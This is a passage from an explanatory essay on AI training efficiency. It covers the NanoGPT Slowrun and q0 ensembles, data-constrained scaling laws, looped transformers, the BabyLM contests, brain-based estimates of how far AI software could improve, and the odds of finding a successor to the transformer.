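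Q Labs converts losses into data efficiency with a reference curve. It trained ordinary nanochat models on 100 million to 2 billion tokens and recorded the best loss at each amount. On that curve, a loss of 3.402 corresponds to about 390 million tokens, or a data efficiency of 3.9x. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported 10x, from an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged) with 18 billion parameters in total. By June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) had reached 12.9x.

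The paper also gives losses for shorter runs, which show roughly where the gain came from. The second and third rows of this table show the same conversion applied to those losses.

| Trained on the same 100 million tokens | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.732 | 1x |
| Slowrun model, one pass | 3.802 | 2.3x |
| Slowrun model, four passes | 3.365 | 4.0x |
| Eight models, 32 passes each | 3.048 | 10x |
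| q0, 256 passes in total | 3.003 | 12x |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 2.987 | 12.9x |

The first 2.3x comes from the model and its training recipe, before any text is repeated. Measured in doublings, it is about a third of the total. It includes the effects of model size, the optimiser and tuning as well as architectural changes such as extra links from early layers to late ones, so architecture probably accounts for less than a third. Architecture's share could be larger if some of those changes help mainly when the text repeats, but the paper doesn't test them one at a time.

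Most of the rest comes from repetition and averaging. Models that start from different random weights make partly different errors, which cancel when their predictions are averaged. Training each one from scratch is wasteful, so q0 raises and lowers the learning rate every two passes through the data and saves a copy of the model at each low point. Each new copy also learns to imitate the one before it. Without that imitation the loss is 3.028, which lowers the gain from 12x to about 10.8x. q0 also learns how much weight to give each copy. It matches the eight-model ensemble after about 56 passes instead of 256.

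Contestants used a tenth of the text but over 50 times the compute. By the 6ND formula, training the eight models took about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, while training a single nanochat model of under a billion parameters on one pass through a billion tokens takes at most about 5 × 10¹⁸. An ensemble of eight also takes eight times the compute to run, unless the developer distils it into one model, which Mandal and colleagues did not try.

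As in the speedrun, contestants can overfit the held-out text. On Hacker News, a member of the team agreed this was a risk and said they would later switch to different text.

### Why more compute can make a model worse

A model that rereads a text too often memorises it and predicts new text less well. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, start from a version of the scaling law that includes this:

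L = E + A/N^a + B/(UR)^b + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes, and the new constants come from fitting. Each repeated token counts in full in the third term. The last term is the penalty for memorising, which grows with the number of passes and model size and shrinks with more unique text.

With 100 million tokens and fixed training settings, this formula gives a loss that falls until about 10¹⁹ FLOPs and then rises. Baron and colleagues removed the rise by retuning the learning rate and the weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero) for each model size and number of passes, and by using extra compute for ensembles instead of ever larger models. The loss fell from 3.35, the old recipe's best, to under 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. On the Slowrun's reference curve, that is roughly the difference between training on 420 million tokens and training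 on 600 million, a 1.4x gain without any new architecture.

In their fit, averaging two models becomes worthwhile at about 1.4 × 10⁴ · U^1.9 FLOPs, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset. For 100 million tokens, the threshold is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, thousands of times the compute a well-proportioned model needs for one pass over the data. For 10 trillion tokens, it is 7 × 10²⁸, about 100,000 times Chinchilla's training compute. The fit used at most 400 million tokens, so the second figure is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that frontier developers don't yet have the compute to use much of what wins the Slowrun.

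### Looped transformers

The Slowrun model has 30 layers but runs ten of them five times. This makes it a looped transformer, which runs some layers several times with the same weights. Usually a middle block repeats, while the first few and last few layers run once. A repetition takes as many FLOPs as a new block but adds no parameters. Released models also use looping. Nanbeige 4.2 3B, for example, runs its 22 layers twice, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*.

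Schwethelm and colleagues measured what a repetition is worth when the compute is the same. They trained 116 models, each with 20 layers' worth of computation, and replaced N in the scaling law with

N_eff = N_once + r^φ · N_rec

where N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_rec those in the repeated block, and r the number of repetitions. If φ were 1, repeating a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, repeating it would add nothing. They found φ ≈ 0.46, so four repetitions are worth about 1.9 different blocks and take the compute of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as a plain one with 580 million, but took as much compute as a plain one with a billion.

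The value of φ depends on the design. Hyper-connections between repetitions raised it to 0.65. Skipping the weight corrections for early repetitions, a common way to save compute, reduced φ to 0.38 even though it lowered the loss, because the improvement in loss came from having more compute left for text.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) also found in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that on fresh text, a model with two repetitions needs 6% to 8% more compute than one with separate weights for each repetition. They got a larger gain by starting with two passes through the middle block and switching to four partway through training. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, this beat a plain transformer by 1.36x with shared weights and 1.55x with separate ones, and both gains grew with scale. They project 2.7x at 10²⁵ FLOPs for separate weights. One run at 1.2 ×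 10²¹ FLOPs did slightly better than the fitted curve predicted, but the projection is for about 8,300 times as much compute as that run used.

Looping a model's layers looks better when the amount of training text is fixed. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same tokens and found that a second pass through all the layers gave about two thirds of the improvement from doubling the number of layers, with about half as many parameters as the deeper model.

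Their own design passes each token's finished vector into the processing of the next token, and makes one extra pass through the layers before each prediction. Training it takes about twice the FLOPs per token of a plain transformer with twice the layers, so on the same compute it trains on about half as much text. At the largest compute budget, its loss was 0.718 bits per byte of text, against 0.717 for the plain transformer. That is close to a 2x gain in data efficiency at no extra compute. The gap in loss was 0.014 at the smallest budget, so the gain may depend on scale.

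The case for looping is even stronger when the training text repeats. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens, and the best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. Adding loops took 2.2x less compute to match the best loss of larger, carefully tuned models. Models with separate weights for each loop did not have this advantage, which suggests that overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores, not how many layers it runs.

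### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest to train models on about as many words as a child hears. Entrants get 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The tests cover grammar, world knowledge and how closely models match human behaviour, such as which words people read more slowly. In 2024, more passes over the text improved the scores. The organisers therefore capped total exposure for 2025 at 1 billion words, counting repeats, and at 100 million in the smaller track, whereas the Slowrun has no such cap.

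Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the most popular approach was curriculum learning, which puts the training text in a deliberate order, often from easy to hard. The most effective entries changed the architecture or the training method instead. The winners included a mixture-of-experts model, a diffusion model that learns to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next word, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on a teacher model's feedback. More training FLOPs did not always give better scores.

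Submissions beat the baselines in the interaction track, where a teacher model may help, and in one text-only track. Charpentier and colleagues identify the text-only track as the 10-million-word track in the paper, but as the 100-million-word track in the abstract in the official proceedings.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced BabyLM's fourth edition, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. A separate Chinese contest reported results in July, and 11 of its 18 ranked systems used BERT, a 2018 transformer that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides (*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, 2026). All three track winners were encoder-only models, the family BERT belongs to, so no new architecture won there. Neither contest converts scores into equivalent tokens, so their results can't be used to calculate how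 much more a model could learn from the same data.

### Words heard and tokens read

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes BabyLM's word counts as developmentally realistic. At about 1.3 tokens per word, 100 million words is 130 million tokens. Yandex's model was trained on 17.5 trillion, about 135,000 times as many. That amount is not unusual, since FineWeb alone holds 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026).

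An adult who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 40 years encounters about 440 million, which would cut the ratio to roughly 30,000. The gap is therefore about four and a half orders of magnitude for an adult and just over five for a child.

For a model to learn as much from 130 million tokens as from 17.5 trillion, B in the scaling law would have to fall about 75-fold. The Slowrun's 12.9x gain covers about a fifth of the gap with the child, measured in doublings, and it required hundreds of passes over the text.

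### Senses, evolution and breadth

Children also see, touch and act on the things that people talk about. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) is based on the idea that connecting language to other senses could let models learn from less data. Results so far give this idea little support. In 2024, no entry beat BabyLM's image-and-text baselines, and in 2025 Charpentier and colleagues found that such models were still hard to train. People born blind learn to speak fluently, so sight probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though hearing, touch and conversation could still matter a lot.

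Another objection is that evolution has already done some of the learning. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, less than a gigabyte of information, while 17.5 trillion tokens take up tens of terabytes. The genome can't hold nearly that much knowledge, but it could specify good wiring and good learning rules. To the extent that it does, the gap is room for improvement through better architectures, though evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find those designs.

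The most serious objection seems to be breadth. A large model can answer questions about law and medicine, write code and use dozens of languages, and nobody learns all that from 100 million words. No architecture would let a learner recall a fact that it has never seen and can't infer. The loss on web text depends partly on this breadth, so a person would score badly on it too, and much of the 135,000x is probably unattainable.

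The comparison is fairer for skills that every child has, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. Charpentier and colleagues decided against testing BabyLM models by prompting, because models trained on so little text don't reliably develop this ability. They cite earlier research in which the attention heads responsible for it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times as many as a child hears.

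## Ceilings estimated from the human brain

People also learn with far less computation than large models use in training. Researchers at Forethought used this difference to estimate that AI software could improve by about another twelve orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the gain from 2014 to 2023 comes to a little over four orders of magnitude.

### The argument for twelve orders of magnitude

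Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, reason in four steps:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOPs.
2. GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote, would take about 10²⁹ FLOPs to train.
3. If GPT-6's computations are as useful as the brain's, it is five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person, so at least that much improvement is possible.
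4. The brain is not the best possible learner. Better data and better algorithms could add another four to ten orders of magnitude.

The March 2025 figures total 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The text dated February 2025 adds 4 to 12 in the last step, which makes the midpoint 13. The researchers describe all of it as a rough note in which they have limited confidence.

The third step of the argument works only if a person and GPT-6 are about equally capable once they have finished learning, so that the brain's 10²⁴ FLOPs and the model's 10²⁹ produce the same result. If GPT-6 had instead learned 100,000 times as much as the person, each FLOP would have taught it as much as a FLOP teaches a brain, and there would be no gap in efficiency.

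### How much a brain computes

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOPs matches the central estimate in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. Over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that rate adds up to 10²⁴ FLOPs.

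Carlsmith's main method is to count signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If imitating one signal, along with the changes at the synapse that produce learning, takes 1 to 100 FLOPs, then imitating the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second.

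Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, suggests an upper limit on the brain's computation. It allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, so a brain running on about 20 watts can erase at most 6 × 10²¹ bits per second. At ten erasures per FLOP, the figure Davidson and colleagues use for 8-bit arithmetic, this is a little under 10²¹ FLOPs per second. Carlsmith estimates a less than 10% chance that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOPs per second.

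The table shows how the choice affects the gap between a person and a model. The last column uses 10²⁷ FLOPs, about the size of the largest runs of 2026.

| Brain's FLOPs per second | FLOPs in a lifetime of learning | Gap to a 10²⁹ FLOP model | Gap to a 10²⁷ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 7 orders | 5 orders |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 5 orders | 3 orders |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3 orders | 1 order |
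| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | none | none |

So Carlsmith's plausible range moves Forethought's five orders by two in each direction, and the upper limit removes them.

The numbers in the first column are amounts of arithmetic that would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. They are not conversions of brain activity into FLOPs. Carlsmith stresses that creating this software may be very hard. The true minimum could be lower, which would leave more room for improvement. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, but warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

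The roundworm *C. elegans* gives good reason to distrust any estimate of the brain's computation. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. It is therefore hard to be confident that a few FLOPs per signal capture everything that matters in a brain with about 100 billion neurons.

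FLOP counts also leave out memory. A brain stores what it has learned in the same synapses that do the computing, whereas a GPU has to fetch its parameters from memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose synaptic weights would have taken up 10,000 terabytes. Its creator did not have that much memory and had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. An algorithm that needed only as many FLOPs as a brain could therefore still run slowly on today's chips.

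### Whether evolution counts as training

The 10²⁴ figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a newborn's brain. *Moore's Law*, a wiki entry that quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions an estimate of 10⁴³ FLOPs for evolving the human brain, from a forecast by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra. If that counted as training, a person would need 14 orders of magnitude more compute than the GPT-6 that Forethought imagined, and the comparison would show no headroom. The same entry objects that evolution and laboratory research design things so differently that the compute used by one is weak evidence of the compute needed by the other.

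When measuring headroom, it is better to treat evolution as research than as training, because headroom is a comparison of the compute two methods need after they have been developed. The usual compute figures for AI models also leave out research. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final training run, although OpenAI's projected annual spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

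Knowledge that people have at birth would lower the ceiling, because it would save a child learning that a model has to do from scratch. The genome has little room for such knowledge, so the reduction is small. But evolution may have needed enormous amounts of trial and error to find the learning rules that the genome can carry, which gives some reason to expect that getting near the ceiling will be hard.

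### Whether the model is only as capable as a person

The argument needs a model as capable as a person. GPT-6 now exists, and it is much better than people at some things and worse at others. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. It was able to keep its reasoning from one move to the next in that test. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems.

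When a model can do more than one person could learn in a lifetime, its efficiency gap with the brain is smaller than the ratio of their training FLOPs. Breadth matters most here. Suppose a model can do the work of 1,000 different specialists. Teaching 1,000 people separately takes 1,000 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁷ FLOPs, which is about what the largest models use, so the gap disappears. This overcounts, because one person learning every speciality would need to learn to talk and read only once. If 90% of what each specialist learns is common to all of them, the total is about 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the model is one order of magnitude behind instead of the three found by comparing it with a single person.

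For other abilities, the comparison gives no numerical estimate. A mathematician who solves a famous problem has had one lifetime of learning, like everyone else, and no number of ordinary lifetimes adds up to the same skill. A model that falls short of people at long, messy tasks has used more compute than they have and achieved less. Forethought's researchers acknowledge that a computation in GPT-6 might be more or less useful than one in a brain, and assume, as a rough guess, that the two are equally useful.

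### Replacing 10²⁹ with the training runs of 2026

The assumed 10²⁹ FLOPs would continue the pattern of earlier GPT releases, which were about 100 times apart in size, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the newsletter Transformer. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so two more 100-fold increases would give 2 × 10²⁹. OpenAI broke the pattern in 2025 when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

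The largest run with a published estimate in Epoch AI's database is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Later models are probably somewhat larger. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* identifies them as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips do useful work 40% of the time, a run of 105 days, or about 9 × 10⁶ seconds, comes to

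100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 9 × 10⁶ ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOPs

The 40% comes from a comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, which estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses about 10²⁷ for Mythos. All these estimates rely on chip counts and an assumed rate of use, so they could easily be off by a factor of two, but that hardly matters in an argument about orders of magnitude.

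With 10²⁷ FLOPs, the gap to the brain is three orders of magnitude instead of five. Adding the four to ten orders of magnitude from the last step gives a total of seven to thirteen, with a midpoint of ten. Carlsmith's range for the brain widens the total to between five and fifteen.

The recalculation doesn't mean that the ceiling was always lower. If GPT-6 Astra is as capable as the model Forethought's researchers had in mind, software has already supplied the missing two orders of magnitude. If it is less capable, they assumed a bigger model than anyone has built. Nobody can tell which, because they never described what their GPT-6 would be able to do.

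Training runs of 10²⁹ FLOPs may come within a few years. Frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that data centres planned for 2030 would allow runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 GPUs, which would give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs over the same number of days.

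### What supports the last four to ten

At the midpoint, improvements beyond the brain account for seven of the twelve orders of magnitude, or seven of ten with the 2026 runs. Davidson and colleagues expect these improvements partly because the brain is "severely undertrained", people spend little of their lives in focused study, and they could learn from much better material. They also point out that brains face biological constraints, people can coordinate only through language, some people learn far better than others, and evolution searched blindly. These are good reasons to think that the brain can be surpassed, but they don't establish by how much.

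A formula can at least estimate the effect of undertraining, or having too little data for the size of the network. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and receives the equivalent of one token per second for 10⁹ seconds, its training takes 6 × 10²³ FLOPs by the 6ND rule, close to the 10²⁴ above. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for a balanced model with about 290 million parameters and 7 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train. That is almost five orders of magnitude less, enough to reach the low end of Forethought's range without any other improvement.

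But a transformer with 290 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens is roughly a GPT-2, which is far less capable than an educated adult. The brain must therefore have a much better learning curve than the one used in this calculation, and how much it would gain from more data is unknown.

The numbers are based on people's judgement and come from work that Davidson was then preparing and later published with Tom Houlden as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. In a comment on it, Davidson explains that he interviewed various people about ways to exceed the brain's efficiency and how large they guessed the gains would be, and had others review the results. He included an allowance for further fundamental improvements after one reviewer raised the possibility, because leaving it out would have biased the estimate downwards. He calls the estimates of software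 limits especially speculative.

If the ceiling is twelve orders of magnitude below 10²⁹ FLOPs, the midpoint of the range, the best method would train a model as capable as a person with 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A single H100 could in principle do that in under two minutes. It is about a fifth of the computation that the record speedrun of January 2025 used to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which was about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The low end of the range, nine orders of magnitude, implies 10²⁰ FLOPs, or a little over a day on one H100.

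A gain of twelve orders of magnitude would be less strange if it grew with scale. A method might make a run of 10²⁹ FLOPs equivalent to one of 10⁴¹ with today's methods, yet teach a model little with 10¹⁷. Forethought's argument treats the gain as one number, so it doesn't distinguish a gain that grows with scale from one that is the same at every scale.

### How much of it is architecture

Forethought's researchers count every improvement except more or better chips as software, including training algorithms, synthetic data, improvements after the main training and better use of compute when a model answers. Their figure of twelve covers only training efficiency, and they expect other gains to raise it somewhat.

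The share that belongs to attention and layer design is unknown. The gap between model and brain could come from wiring, but also from things other than architecture, such as better study material, the learning rule, the senses or the order in which a child meets the world. Applying past shares to the twelve orders of magnitude gives very different answers. In Ho and colleagues' estimate, the switch to transformers supplied about a fifth of the historical gain, measured in doublings, and a fifth of twelve orders is 2.4, or about 250x. In Patel and Han's experiment, newer training recipes supplied about a third of the combined gain from recipes and data, and that share of twelve orders would be about four, or over 10,000x. Nothing suggests that future gains will divide as past ones did.

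### Software limits in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters need a software limit because, without one, a model in which AI speeds up AI research can produce infinite growth. Davidson and colleagues set limits for both software and hardware, and add them up to estimate how far such an acceleration could go.

| What improves | Room to improve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 to 13 orders | Comparison with the brain, plus interviews |
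| Chip technology | about 6 orders | Landauer's limit on energy per FLOP |
| Number of chips, powered on Earth | about 5 orders | Share of electricity and available sunlight |
| Number of chips, powered from space | a further 9 orders | The sun's total output |

The chip figure is the easiest to check. With 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule and ten erasures per FLOP, a chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's 10¹³. Only hardware that avoids erasing bits could do better. The software figure is the largest of the figures for Earth, but it is not based on a comparable physical law.

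Davidson and Houlden simulate AI systems that improve AI software. They vary the distance to the limit from run to run, because a more distant limit leaves room for a longer acceleration. In the discussion that followed, Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than their simulated range, and that a wider range would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely.

*Brain Efficiency* argues that there is much less room for improvement. If the brain is already close to the practical limits of physics, matching it will use up most of the available gains and leave little for a rapid acceleration afterwards. This argument applies more to hardware than to algorithms, because a brain could be nearly optimal in the energy it uses per operation and still perform far more operations than learning requires.

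Hardware has improved by this much before, with the cost of a transistor falling by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. But early transistors were crude, whereas the last step of Forethought's argument requires an improvement of four to ten orders of magnitude over the human brain, which is already very good at learning.

### Distance and difficulty

Even if we knew the exact ceiling, we would not know how hard the gains are to find. Davidson and colleagues focus on physical limits and set aside human constraints, but write that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches those limits.

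At a steady 3x a year, efficiency would take about 25 years to improve by twelve orders of magnitude, and at 1.6x a year almost 60. But if each year brings 80% as many doublings as the year before, gains starting at 3x a year would total only about 240x, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. Efficiency would then level off far below the limit, whether the limit was five orders of magnitude away or fifteen.

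The size of a gain also doesn't indicate how hard it is to achieve. The Chinchilla correction cut compute several-fold in large runs without any new kind of layer, while the Yale students in the speedrun tried about two dozen other ideas and saved less than 1%.

The brain is proof that some learner can reach human ability with whatever amount of compute a brain uses. This is stronger evidence than any extrapolated trend, but it doesn't show how to build such a learner. Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists don't know what task most of the brain's circuits perform, apart from those close to the senses and muscles.

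## The case for and against an undiscovered better method

*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that someone will find a successor to the transformer that is "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs".

Arguing about whether a better method remains undiscovered requires specifying how much better it would be. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8x to 29x in small experiments, and would be thousands of times at frontier budgets if the fitted curves hold that far. A cautious version of the claim is that some undiscovered architecture would match the best current models on the same data with at most a tenth of their training FLOPs, at the size of today's largest runs. The current models must include hybrids and mixture-of-experts designs, because otherwise the claim would count gains that developers already have.

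The brain mostly bears on whether a better architecture exists, while the research record since 2017 is mainly evidence of how hard one is to find. Someone could therefore accept that a better architecture exists and still doubt that anyone will find it soon.

### The brain and a "simple(ish) core"

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes makes an ambitious version of the argument from the brain. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and Byrnes regards it as one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. Its design has to fit in the genome and changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet it was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

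Byrnes expects a human-level learner to need about a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, and one H100 at full speed could do a thousandth of that in about a week. That smaller amount is below Carlsmith's plausible range for a lifetime of human learning, which starts at 10²² FLOPs. The size of the gain therefore depends on Byrnes's view of which computations the brain performs, and anyone who prefers Carlsmith's central estimate would expect a much smaller gain.

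A short algorithm can still take a long time to find. The core of the transformer fits on a page, but it appeared twenty years after the LSTM.

The cortex may also depend less on a single idea than Byrnes suggests. Evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful or at least harmless, so the cortex probably combines many innovations. If so, copying some of them should give part of the gain, and researchers would see a series of ordinary improvements. Byrnes instead expects the new approach to look irrelevant until it is at most about 30 person-years of work from superhuman ability. He could be right if the pieces help only in combination, or if researchers happen to copy the crucial one last.

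The main reason to doubt that Byrnes's argument applies to architecture is that he has in mind a different learning algorithm, one that doesn't learn by imitating human text. He points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, while a language model trained on no grammatical text would not. If the brain's efficiency comes from how it learns, replacing attention with another layer and training the model the same way would capture little of it.

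### One jump in about a decade

The transformer itself is the other main reason to expect a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance that its successor takes more than another x years to arrive is 9/(9 + x). That gives a 50% chance of a successor within nine years, 25% within three years and 5% within six months, as well as a 5% chance that it takes more than 170 years.

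We can also treat jumps as random events with a constant average rate. One jump in ten years suggests a rate of 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one more within five years is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 5) ≈ 39%

But a single event is consistent with very different rates. The usual 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6 expected events. For a ten-year period, that interval covers rates from one jump every 400 years to one every two years.

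| Assumption | Chance of a jump within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One jump in 10 years | 39% | 63% |
| Lowest rate in the 95% interval | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Highest rate in the 95% interval | 94% | over 99% |
| One jump in the 29 years since the LSTM | 16% | 29% |
| Lindy's law, 9 years after the transformer | 36% | 53% |

Even this table overstates the rate of discovery, because we chose a ten-year window knowing that it included the transformer. The number of researchers has also grown enormously, which should shorten the wait, but the easiest ideas have been found, which should lengthen it. Astral Codex Ten expects the growth in researchers to matter more. Byrnes estimates that the kind of human-level AI he describes is 5 to 25 years away, but adds that nobody really knows.

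The transformer may not be a close precedent either. It freed language models from the fixed-size state of recurrent networks, and it is hard to name a missing ability that matters as much today. Tracking a long series of changes is one candidate, but hybrids can already do it, and their gain is about 1.8x.

### Methods that GPUs and small tests could hide

A better architecture could already exist that nobody has tested properly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this idea to the transformer. As chips specialise in running transformers, researchers may neglect other designs, such as text diffusion models.

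A new design could need ten times fewer FLOPs than a transformer and still take just as long to train, if GPUs did useful work 4% of the time when running it, compared with 40% for the transformer. Most researchers would drop such a design. Its saving would still count as headroom in FLOPs, but nobody could use it without new software or chips.

Hardware probably delays good methods more often than it blocks them. MiniMax found that linear recurrent layers left GPUs idle much of the time, but Olmo Hybrid, which uses such layers, trains slightly faster than the transformer it replaced.

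Small experiments can also rank methods badly. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) started from a transformer with 223 million parameters and a loss of 1.838. Changing the activation function in its feed-forward network to SwiGLU lowered the loss to 1.789, and a mixture-of-experts design lowered it to 1.785. The two changes looked about equally good at that size, but later work puts the mixture-of-experts gain at about 7x for a run of 10²² FLOPs.

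The main reply, from Forethought's discussion of scale-dependent methods, is that if nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100x, instead of 1,000x for a good one, so somebody would notice. This argument works well for methods that behave like the transformer. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and grew about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. An implementation that wasted nine tenths of its compute would have overtaken the LSTM at 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which an H100 can perform in a few seconds.

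A method that starts far behind would be much harder to notice. If it were 100 times less efficient than the transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOPs but gained on it at that same pace, it would break even at about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or at 1.4 × 10²² if its first implementation also wasted nine tenths of the compute. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for frontier runs, a test of the larger size takes almost 10,000 H100-hours, or about $30,000 at the hourly price that nanochat paid. A large lab could easily afford it, but would have little reason to run it on a design that had lost badly in every smaller test. If the trend continued to 10²⁷ FLOPs, a good implementation would be about 1,100 times more efficient than the transformer.

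No known method has behaved like this. The transformer was already ahead in the smallest runs in the comparison, and the gain from mixture-of-experts grows much more slowly. Researchers could look for steep loss curves instead of low losses, but the slopes of the transformer and the LSTM differed by only about 0.03, a difference that takes careful tuning at several sizes to detect.

Current claims of a successor are hard to judge for the same reason. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model that the company Pathway calls "post-transformer". It solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 reasoning test. A small OpenAI model scored slightly higher at about 11 times the running cost, and many larger models score far higher. Pathway's researchers think their design will improve with size. The comparison covers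 the cost of answering puzzles and doesn't measure how much compute the design needs to match a transformer's loss on text.

### What nine years of attempts show

Most proposed improvements to the transformer have given little benefit when other people tested them. Fedus and colleagues rebuilt dozens of published variants in one codebase and trained them with the same settings. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped tended to be minor changes, such as a different activation function, to need more parameters or computation, or to have been developed in the same codebase. To check for mistakes, the team contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new implementations were correct.

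The original transformer may have been close to ideal, or improvements may often depend on details of the code and task where they were first found. The team favoured the second explanation.

An idea that fails such a test can still prove useful later. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, was one of the worst performers. The researchers tried 25 configurations, and none matched the ordinary transformer. Looped transformers of 2026 use a related idea and do well when training text is scarce.

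Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens with the same recipe. Three runs of the unmodified model showed how much scores vary by chance. After a correction for testing so many changes, only two improvements remained, and one of these made training collapse at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, sets below-average attention weights to exactly zero. It raised the average score on 12 tests by 0.9 points.

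The results at 3 billion parameters were somewhat more favorable. Seven changes that had looked helpful in the smaller model still looked helpful, with gains of 0.9 to 1.7 points, although their ranking changed. All seven gains were measured against a single baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would have inflated them all.

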